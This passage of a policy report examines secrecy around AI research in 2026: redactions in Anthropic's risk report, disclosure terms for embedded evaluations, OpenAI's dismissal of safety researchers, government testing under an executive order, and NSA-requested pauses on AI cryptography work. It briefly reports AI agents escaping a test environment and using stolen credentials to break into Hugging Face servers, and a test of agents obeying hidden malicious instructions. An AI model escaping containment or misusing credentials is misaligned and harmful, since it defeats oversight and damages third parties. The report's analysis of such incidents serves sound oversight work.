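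The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### Would publication help rivals or help safety?

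Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is both a safety argument and a commercial one. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing dangerously fast has a good reason not to help other laboratories speed up, but a company that wants to stay ahead of those laboratories would remove the same passages. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on the industry to slow down that September, which makes the safety motive believable but doesn't rule out the commercial one.

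In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues for publishing as much of an evaluator's evidence as possible. She regards competitors' ability to learn from a report as a benefit. Law and custom make it hard for rival companies to share details privately, so they learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, which are rarely detailed enough for another laboratory to copy the methods. Publication also lets outside scientists, who have less to gain from faster development, help set standards and judge whether the evaluator did a good job or went easy on the company.

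Cotra and Anthropic may both be right, because they are mostly discussing different information. Everyone is safer if a rival copies a better way to catch misbehaving agents, but the AI race speeds up if it copies a cheaper way to train models. Some evidence falls into both groups, such as data on which stages of research AI has sped up most. Cotra accepts that companies will need some redactions, and that METR's own report on a security incident at OpenAI did not include all its working materials.

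### Possible disclosure agreements

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, examine how companies and evaluators could settle such questions in advance. An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually at its offices. The study compares four levels of public disclosure:

| What the evaluator discloses | What the public learns | Main weakness |
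|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that the assessment happened | No outside pressure to fix problems |
| A statement | The company, the purpose and the dates | Readers may mistake participation for a good result |
| A summary report | Main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | Readers cannot judge the evidence |
| A detailed report | Also the methods, the evidence and the open questions | More work, and more risk of exposing secrets |

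At any of the four levels, the company would receive the full findings. For the two kinds of report, it could have a limited time to point out errors and request redactions, while the evaluator kept control of the text. An agreement might also include an exit clause that let the company block publication of the findings, as long as the public learned the assessment's purpose and dates. This might persuade a nervous company to take part. But companies would presumably use the clause when the findings were bad, so readers might come to see a notice with only the purpose and dates as a warning.

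Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. Companies would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information and could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavorable. Evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions, and companies would publish their plans for acting on the recommendations.

These terms would improve on some earlier ones. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the security incident at OpenAI, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the work and its terms. The *Frontier Risk Report* did not mark every place where supporting context had been removed.

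The effect the proposal would have had in November is less clear. The study cites limits suggested by Amodei as similar to its own, and those would let a company redact commercially sensitive information, which easily includes data on how it trains its models. A narrower rule would need someone other than the company to decide whether a passage was sensitive enough to remove.

Evaluators have their own reasons to avoid conflict with the companies they assess. They depend on those companies for access and perhaps for future work, and some may hope to be hired by them. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between assessments, disclosing conflicts of interest, and making evaluators wait before they take a job with a company they have assessed. They also want agreements to protect evaluators from legal action over good-faith work. None of these measures gives evaluators much leverage,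 because a company can still stop inviting them back.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute grew out of a security incident that OpenAI had revealed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August.

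The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news on October 1 that OpenAI had fired safety researchers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the newspaper reported that the case concerned alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The researchers published a letter denying misconduct on October 8, and OpenAI replied the next day.

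ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter also said that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

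Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, that its stated reason was their handling of information, or that METR was investigating at OpenAI's invitation. The researchers themselves say that Korbak had communicated with METR and Balesni had shared materials outside the company. The two sides disagree about whether any of this broke the rules and whether the rules were the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI did not say publicly which policies the three had broken or what information was involved, so outsiders cannot tell whether the disclosures were dangerous, commercially damaging or harmless.

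Both accounts could be partly true. If a confidentiality policy is broad enough, a researcher may break it while doing ordinary safety work, and managers can choose when to enforce it.

Whatever the motive, the case may make embedded assessments less useful. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive conversations where evaluators cannot see them. Their proposed legal protections mostly cover evaluators, though an agreement could also preserve existing whistleblowing rights. It would help if agreements also gave employees written guidance on what they could discuss with an evaluator and whom to ask about borderline cases.

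### Would a government reviewer be more independent?

A company that reviews its own research has to protect the public, its trade secrets and its reputation at the same time. For some findings, such as the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December 2026, the danger is obvious enough that the motive hardly matters. The motive matters more when a company removes evidence about its rate of progress or rejects a paper that compares its model unfavorably with a rival's. The person making the decision may not know which motive was strongest, and nobody outside the company can check.

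A government reviewer would not lose sales if a paper showed that one company's model was less safe than another's, and could reject a company's claim that an embarrassing result was too dangerous to publish. But governments also have secrets and reputations to protect, as the NSA's denials about DES and Melvin Goodman's complaint against the CIA suggest. A government that buys AI systems and wants to stay ahead of China would share some of the companies' reasons for hiding a training method. It might also want to hide a report that its favored supplier had built an unsafe model.

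The larger problem is that prepublication review cannot make a company publish a paper. If OpenAI did hold back studies of job losses, a government office that could veto papers would never have received them. Such an office would add a second review after the company's own, and the company could blame the government for a delay it wanted anyway.

Officials could do more about selective secrecy by reading what companies remove. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could send a largely unredacted report to a government body in very serious cases that a company has failed to resolve. Mowshowitz accepted the November redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for more of what it knows. An official with the full text could check whether each redaction matched the company's stated reason, without having power to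 censor the rest.

The choice of agency would also matter, because an intelligence service may want to exploit a weakness that a safety regulator wants companies to fix. The cryptographers' 1981 scheme was meant to address this conflict by letting the NSA's director choose only a minority of its appeal committee. A similar committee for AI would need members who could understand the evidence but did not work for the company or its competitors, and many people with that expertise work for one of them.

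## The United States government and unpublished AI findings in 2026

In 2026, no law gave the federal government general power to review AI companies' papers. But officials had early access to new models, controlled the government's own test reports, and had enough influence to stop a line of research by asking. They used all three between June and December.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a testing system.

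The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark to measure how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who will use it next.

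The government can have access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer's planned release to those partners. The public may wait longer, because the order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14.

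The order covers models but not papers. A company could publish a paper on its training method the day the government starts testing. If researchers used an older, already released model to find a weakness in a cipher, neither the model nor their paper would go through the framework.

The order also includes a disclaimer that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution of new AI models". Publication here means making a model available, for example by posting its weights online, so the disclaimer would not help a researcher who objected to government review of a paper. The disclaimer also limits only one section of the order, and officials can still use other laws.

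Officials who test a model may still learn much of what they would learn from a paper. NSA staff with a month's access could repeat a company's experiments and might find the same weaknesses. They would have to protect the company's confidential information.

### A voluntary system with unpublished rules

The administration said it had finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The text was still secret on September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration later declined to hand over key documents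 anyway, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There is good reason to keep the benchmark secret. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hard hacking test might help hackers. This reasoning does not apply to deadlines, appeals or the definition of a trusted partner. The Pentagon publishes such rules for its own prepublication reviews. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

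Events in June also raised doubts about whether the system was voluntary. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working toward a general release as quickly as possible. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

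*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that no company could safely refuse a request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, had already reached a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict such models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

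The known delay to GPT-5.6 was less than two weeks, from its limited launch to its reported approval. Other models may have waited longer. In the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name the models or explain what was wrong with them.

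The NSA helps decide how the government treats a company's next model, so a company that wants a quick launch has a reason to agree when the agency asks it to leave a finding out of a research paper. Some people suspected Xerox of a similar motive in 1989, when it shelved Merkle's encryption paper while seeking an export license.

### The reports that CAISI stopped publishing

The government also reportedly withheld its own findings. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cited another outlet's report that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do. That outlet relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

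The Associated Press later confirmed that the center "has stopped publishing its research". Its November 8 story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also reported that the center had no permanent leader. By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Another version of the story, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

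There seems to be no public list of the evaluations the center has completed but not released. Its earlier work gives some idea of what readers lost. In September 2025 it published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. One test measured how easily hidden instructions could divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models. A business choosing between the models could use that result, which came from a tester that sold neither.

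Without such reports, readers depend more on companies' accounts of their own models and on outside evaluators, whose evidence companies can often redact. In July, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that sets technical standards, announced a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The platform may fill part of the gap left by those reports, but only if NIST publishes the grades.

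The halt needed no new law and raised little risk of a First Amendment challenge, because the government was deciding what to publish under its own name. The security case is stronger for reports on unreleased American models, which could show a foreign government what to steal or prepare for. A report on a Chinese model with public weights reveals much less, since anyone with enough computing power can download the model and run similar tests. The halt looks like overclassification, at least for the public models.

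### The cryptography findings, from summer to December

The fullest account of the research pause is the Reuters story published by Geo News, which also summarizes earlier reports by The Information and the *New York Times*. VandeHei's article adds details of the private talks before the pause.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer | AI companies and the administration begin private talks about progress on mathematics relevant to encryption |
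| October | Anthropic puts its AI cryptography research on hold |
| November | Google brings its cryptography research almost to a standstill |
| November 30 | The Information reports a recent pause at OpenAI |
| December 2 | The NSA urges faster migration to post-quantum cryptography |
| December 3 | The *New York Times* reports that the NSA had asked for the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement |
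| December 6 | Reuters reports the pause at Google and the NSA's proposed rules |

VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. The joint statement on Anthropic's website describes weaknesses that researchers at two of the companies had already found. Both accounts can be true, because a weakness may make an attack easier without making it practical.

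Reuters' two anonymous sources said all three companies had paused work at the NSA's request, while VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had. The evidence is stronger for Anthropic and OpenAI, because the *Times* had reported their pauses separately. The joint statement does not mention a pause. Anthropic and Google did not answer questions from Reuters, and OpenAI referred Reuters to the joint statement.

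It is also unclear how much research the pause covers. On November 30, while its work was reportedly on hold, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical way to attack the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that independent cryptographers judged the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic may have finished this work before the pause, or the NSA may have objected only to research on older encryption. According to the joint statement, the published work is unrelated to the weaknesses the companies withheld.

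The companies' disclosures led to the public warning of December 2. The *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, issued by the White House cyber office and the two agencies, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Another executive order, 14412, had already directed agencies in June to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the government's call the same day as the statement.

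### What the NSA proposed

The NSA then wanted rules for any research that continued. According to the Reuters story in Geo News, it had shared its proposals with the companies. The rules would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, give the NSA a first look at significant findings, and limit the ability of commercial AI users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

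A company that only has to send the NSA a copy of a paper can publish it the next day, so a first look is not necessarily prepublication review. If the company has to wait for an answer, the NSA can delay the paper, indefinitely if there is no deadline. Under the voluntary scheme of 1981, cryptographers could ignore the agency's advice. Nobody has reported whether companies could do the same under the new proposals.

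Government contractors often need clearances, but Reuters noted that officials have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. A cryptographer could prove a theorem at home without seeing a government document, so officials would probably struggle to detect a violation. At a large AI company, they could at least control who used the strongest models.

The limits on commercial users would probably affect the most people. A company that designs a new encryption product wants to attack it before criminals do, and its request to an AI model may look just like a criminal's. A government rule could make every American AI company tighten its safeguards as Anthropic and OpenAI were doing, but it would not affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

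Reuters could not establish the proposals' legal status, their scope, or which agency would enforce them. Executive Order 14409 offers no obvious legal basis, since its framework is voluntary and covers models rather than research findings. The next day, Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported that major companies and independent experts insisted the controls would harm national security. There was no sign that the NSA had adopted the controls.

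### The case for government control

Secrecy gives defenders time to replace old encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to replace it in their own systems but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems done sooner. Many organizations will need longer. In March, Google set 2029 as its recommended deadline, which was considered ambitious at the time. Some equipment has built-in encryption that can't be replaced, so its owner has to replace the whole machine. If the companies published their methods now, they could expose everyone who had not finished.

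The danger would continue after the migration. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. New encryption cannot protect messages that have already been copied, so a method for breaking the old encryption could stay valuable for as long as those messages mattered. This makes it harder to set a fixed date for releasing the findings than it was for the DNA screening paper, which could come out once developers had updated their software.

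These arguments support withholding the methods, as the companies were already doing, but they do not explain why research had to stop. The reason was apparently the risk of theft. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it in its own attempts to break encryption. AI companies are responsible for their own security, and a pause would leave fewer attacks for a spy to steal. But the models would remain, and a thief who took the weights of one capable of finding these weaknesses could continue the research elsewhere. Better security around the models may therefore matter more than a pause.

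Altman was more concerned with who should make the decision. In a podcast released on December 6, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees the results. The NSA may know which government systems still rely on the old encryption, or what foreign code-breakers have achieved. A company cannot properly judge the danger of publication without that information. OpenAI needs officials' goodwill when it launches models, which gives Altman a reason to agree with them in public, but his endorsement was not simply self-serving, because the pause also takes research time from his company.

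VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the staff and expertise to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis, and he called its response "smart, proactive thinking". But the agency also breaks codes and could benefit if foreign users kept vulnerable systems. In this case it issued its public warning sooner than even the companies had expected, which suggests that it put defense first. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, a question that only people with access to classified information could answer.

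### The case against it

Foreign laboratories do not have to stop when the NSA asks. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that they would do the research Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The joint statement cites a similar point by Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

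A source in the Reuters story on Geo News said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. If Chinese models are about 90 days behind American ones, the delay is roughly two-thirds of the lead. The 90-day estimate is for models in general, and Chinese researchers may be further behind in this specialty. But foreign laboratories also learned from the December announcements that AI could find weaknesses in encryption, which gives them a good reason to start looking.

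The rules would also divide research teams by nationality. American AI companies employ experts from many countries, and the companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign staff or reserve important work for Americans. According to one of Reuters' sources, the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then bar them from reading it. Officials could avoid the worst cases by clearing experts from allied countries, but that would take time, and some of those experts might prefer to take their knowledge to a foreign laboratory.

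A pause also leaves defenders less time. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test models' cryptographic abilities before release partly because finding a weakness early gives defenders longer to respond. Defenders need that time most during a migration, when organizations are about to rely on new standards. Anthropic's published work on those standards shows the benefit of open research, because outside cryptographers had examined it within days and could reassure users. If the pause covers such work, the government is asking everyone to adopt replacements while some of the best tools for testing them go unused.

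The NSA could reduce this harm by allowing tests of the new standards and restricting only attacks on the old ones. The boundary would sometimes be hard to draw, because a mathematical technique developed for one system can work on another. George Davida made a similar objection to the 1981 scheme. Still, a narrow rule with some disputed cases would harm defenders less than a general standstill.

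### Confusion after the December warning

The NSA did not identify the affected systems on December 2. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agency's detailed guidance was aimed mainly at classified and military networks and their contractors. But everyone who used encryption had reason to worry. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

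Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Well-known security experts published guesses about what the companies had found, some based on unnamed sources and others on clues in the NSA's guidance. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the advisories. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

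NIST, which sets the government's civilian encryption standards, might have settled some of these questions. Late on December 3, it posted a short statement expressing confidence in the post-quantum standards and promising an earlier date for retiring the old ones. Soghoian notes that NIST seemed to be responding to Anthropic's published research and did not address the private disclosures. Academic cryptographers were mostly silent, and he understood that those who knew the details had promised to keep them secret. He wants the government to brief more of them and let them speak, and he wants NIST, rather than the NSA, to speak publicly for the government.

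Soghoian's main worry is that frightened organizations will replace their encryption too quickly. A rushed upgrade costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline, as a network change recently did at the Federal Aviation Administration. The warning was meant to make people hurry, so some disruption was probably unavoidable. A full account of the weaknesses might also have caused a larger fall in bitcoin's price, and would have helped attackers.

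But some of the confusion was avoidable. On December 5 the companies explained that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's published papers. These two facts helped users identify the systems they could rely on but gave little help to anyone trying to find the attack. The government could have included both in its announcement three days earlier.

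## What the cases show about delay, overclassification and leakage

The table compares the main cases. "Unknown" means that there seems to be no public figure.

| Case | Who was bound | Who decided | Usual delay | Share of work restricted | How knowledge escaped | Could outsiders find it themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon review | Current and former personnel | Pentagon reviewers and the offices they consult | Target of 20 working days for technical papers; actual time unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on the subject |
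| CIA review | Current and former staff | The CIA's review board | 13 days in 1982; later projected at over a year for books | Unknown | Press reports and official releases | Sometimes, from public sources |
| Uranium papers, 1940 | Physicists who cooperated | A committee of scientists | About five years for withheld papers | Unknown | Spies, and the silence itself | Yes, in part |
| Nuclear data since 1946 | Everyone | Congress, through a legal definition; officials can declassify | No limit; much laser fusion work stayed secret until the early 1990s | Everything within the definition | Interviews, public sources and research abroad | Yes, in several cases |
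| Patent secrecy orders | Patent applicants | Defense agencies | Up to a year, renewable without limit | Unknown | Talks given before the order | Unknown |
| Voluntary cryptography review, 1980s | Authors who chose to submit | Authors, on the NSA's advice | Unknown | The NSA objected to about 7 percent | Unknown | Unknown |
| Attack on DES | IBM's designers | IBM, after talks with the NSA | About 15 years | The whole method | Independent rediscovery | Yes, after about 15 years |
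| GCHQ's public-key methods | GCHQ staff | GCHQ | More than 20 years | All three results | Independent rediscovery | Yes, the practical methods within four years |
| Export controls | Anyone sharing controlled technology with foreigners | Commerce and State departments | Unknown | Unknown overall; about a sixth of the papers at San Diego in 1982 | Espionage, purchases and illegal sales | Depends on the technology |
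| Bird flu papers | Two research teams | Journals and two governments, with expert advice | Seven to eight months | Nothing in the end | A conference talk and copies among colleagues | Disputed |
| DNA screening paper | The authors, by choice | The authors and a nonprofit | Two years | Redesigned sequences and other sensitive material | No known escape | Yes, with open tools |
| AI companies' own papers | Employees | Employers | Six months for some Google DeepMind papers; otherwise unknown | Unknown | Employees talking to reporters; work by outsiders | Yes for GPT-2, within six months |
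| AI cryptography findings, 2026 | Companies that agreed | Companies, at the NSA's request | No end date announced | Unknown | No known escape of the methods | Two companies found weaknesses separately; foreign progress unknown |

The column on how much work reviewers restricted has the most gaps. Only the NSA's voluntary scheme has a published approval rate, and the NSA itself supplied the figure.

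### Why reviews slow down

The CIA's reviews slowed as its board received more material. Broad rules create some of this work. In one exchange that the Knight Institute obtained, a former FBI employee asked whether he had to submit a novel about people who rob armored trucks. He had set it in 1988, before he joined the bureau, in a city where he had never worked. The FBI's reviewers told him to submit it anyway because it might reveal sensitive techniques.

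Few people work mainly on prepublication review. In fiscal 2024, agencies had the equivalent of 58 full-time staff on it and 539 on freedom of information requests, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system. These figures cover people whose primary duty is declassification, so they probably leave out many of the specialists who read referred manuscripts alongside other work.

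Consulting more offices adds delay even if each office is fairly prompt. Suppose each has an 80 percent chance of answering within a month, independently of the others. A paper that needs approval from four offices then has only a 41 percent chance of clearing in that time, because it has to wait for the slowest. Review takes even longer if the offices read the paper one after another.

The Moynihan Commission's *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* (1997) found that agencies often had to refer old secrets to one another for review before releasing them. Agencies had no deadline for answering these referrals. According to the report's chapter *Common Sense Declassification and Public Access*, referrals made up as much as a third of the State Department's declassification work. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that 90 percent of what it produced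 needed another agency's review before release.

Where deadlines exist, agencies often miss them. People who fail to get a document declassified can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026. According to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), more than half reached the panel because an agency had not responded in time. In fiscal 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals, closed 44 others and received 34 new ones. At that net rate of 24 cases a year, clearing the backlog would take about 50 years. New procedures allow the panel to send undecided cases back to the agencies and settle similar appeals together, so the backlog may shrink faster.

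Software could help with the volume. By June 2024 the State Department had reviewed 450,000 diplomatic cables for declassification with the help of AI. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes tests of similar tools that their developers hope to use for prepublication review. A program may be good at finding known secrets in a memoir, but a specialist would still have to judge a new scientific result, because it may not resemble anything the government has already marked as secret.

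### Why reviewers restrict too much

A reviewer who clears a damaging paper may face an inquiry, but one who cuts a harmless passage will probably hear only from the author. Suppose publishing a paper would bring the public a benefit worth 10, while misuse of the paper would do harm worth 1,000. The public is better off without the paper only if the chance of misuse is above 1 percent. But a reviewer who would take full blame for any misuse, and feels only a tenth of the loss from withholding the paper, will withhold it if the chance is above 0.1 percent. Even an honest and careful reviewer could therefore withhold papers with a risk between 0.1 and 1 percent, although publishing them would do more good than harm.

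Officials who classify documents have similar incentives. The Moynihan Commission found that 94 percent of classification decisions over six years came from people who were repeating or interpreting earlier decisions. About three million government and industry employees could classify information this way. Most agencies did not evaluate how well these employees did it, and many did not require them to put their names on the documents they marked. The commission reasoned that people who are unlikely to answer for a decision have little reason to think hard about it. When its staff asked why certain briefing slides were classified, one person replied, "This is just the way we prepare our materials." One intelligence agency had classified a memo about a family day because the official who signed it was under cover, although leaving out the name would have been enough.

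The commission wanted classifiers to explain their decisions in more detail, and it wanted those decisions to count in their performance reviews. Its main recommendation was a law to govern classification, which presidents had controlled mostly through executive orders. Blanton (2016) told Congress in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today on Arbitrary and Capricious* that most of the commission's recommendations had never been carried out.

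A reviewer can also have reason to limit its objections, as the NSA did while cryptographers could stop sending it papers. An AI company has more reason to be cautious about publishing, because withholding a paper may also protect its sales.

### How knowledge escaped

Prepublication review could not have stopped most of the serious leaks. Klaus Fuchs passed on bomb designs directly, Soviet agencies stole or bought Western technology, Georgy Flerov drew his conclusions from the absence of published papers, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack on DES.

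Prepublication review is better at catching honest mistakes, such as the 1940 letter on neptunium. Agencies presumably catch some of these, but they don't publish how many.

Review can also create new ways for information to leak. Each referral gives more people access to the text, and Ralph Merkle's encryption paper leaked through one of Xerox's reviewers. A public attempt to block publication also suggests that the text is accurate and important, as the lawsuit over the hydrogen bomb article did.

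How soon someone rediscovers a secret depends heavily on how many capable groups are looking for it. Suppose each group has a 5 percent chance of finding a result in any given year. A single group would take 20 years on average, while the first of ten groups working independently would find it in about two and a half. The numbers are illustrative, but a difference in how many groups were looking may help explain why outsiders took so much longer to find the attack on DES than to find GCHQ's practical public-key methods.

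### How much does the government overclassify?

Officials have given very different estimates of how much information is overclassified. For more than a decade before the Moynihan Commission's report, ISOO estimated that between 1 and 10 percent of classified documents did not need to be classified. Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of the National Security Council, thought only 10 percent of classification protected legitimate secrets. In 1985, the staff of two House subcommittees proposed rules under which about nine-tenths of classified information would no longer qualify. Their figure measures how much a stricter standard would release, not the error rate under the existing rules.

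The best-known estimate of overclassification comes from a congressional hearing in August 2004. According to Secrecy News' *Half of All Secrets Are Improperly Classified, Official Says* (2004), a congressman pressed Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon intelligence official, for a percentage, and she answered, "How about if I say 50-50?" Government Executive's *Agencies misuse classification authority, managers say* (2004) reported that William Leonard, then the head of ISOO, put the share of mistakes at "almost even beyond 50-50" where classifiers had to use their judgment. Both had extensive experience of the system, but they were giving opinions, not counts. The Washington Times (2004) reported that the subcommittee's chairman had heard estimates from 10 to 90 percent.

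People also disagree about what counts as overclassification. Unredacted's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (2013), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, points out that a 2010 law required agencies to reduce overclassification but did not define it. The post argues that too many documents meet the official standard for classification but should not be classified. An inspector who only checked whether officials had followed the rules would count those documents as correctly classified.

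The appeals panel ruled on 3,168 documents between 1996 and 2019, according to the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019). It released 32 percent in full and 43 percent in part, and kept 25 percent classified. In fiscal 2024 it released 20 of 33 documents in full and six in part.

These rates are probably higher than a random sample would give. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) reports that a core group of researchers and historians filed most of the appeals, and they presumably know which documents are worth pursuing. Many of the documents are decades old, so a release may mean only that the information no longer needs protection. Some cases reach the panel because an agency never answered, so there is no agency decision to overrule. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) explains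 that the panel decides by majority vote, so it can release a document even if the agency that classified it objects.

Challenges from inside the government succeed much less often. People with access to classified information can dispute its classification, and they did so 721 times in fiscal 2017. According to ISOO's *2017 Report to the President*, officials upheld 88 percent of the disputed decisions and overturned 8 percent in whole or in part. The six main intelligence agencies together reported only three challenges. These cases are not a random sample either, because employees choose what to challenge and may not want to dispute a colleague's judgment.

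ISOO's inspectors look at documents that nobody has appealed. In fiscal 2024 they examined 161 documents from five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent. The most common was a missing list of sources, and some documents had the wrong expiry date. The inspectors also check for overclassification, but the published total does not separate overclassification from other errors. Four of the five agencies mainly used secrets that other agencies had produced, so the sample is weak evidence about the Pentagon or the CIA.

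In 1994 President Clinton ordered a bulk declassification of old records at the National Archives. Officials set aside the files they thought were highly sensitive, then released 40 million pages without checking each line. The Moynihan Commission found no indication that they had released anything that still needed protection. Some harm may have gone unnoticed, but the result suggests that many old records stay classified mainly because nobody has time to review them.

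The last detailed government-wide figures on the cost and volume of classification are from fiscal 2017. ISOO estimated that the government spent $18.39 billion on security classification that year and companies spent another $1.49 billion. Agencies reported 58,501 new classification decisions and about 49 million that repeated or interpreted earlier ones, though ISOO had trouble verifying the 49 million figure. The spending also protected real secrets, so the total doesn't measure the cost of overclassification.

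ISOO's later reports contain less information. The next one was 12 pages long, down from 69, according to Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019). In its fiscal 2024 report, ISOO gave no total for either cost or volume and warned that the cost data are unreliable. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not tell whether the drop before 2024 was real or came from a change in how agencies counted spending.

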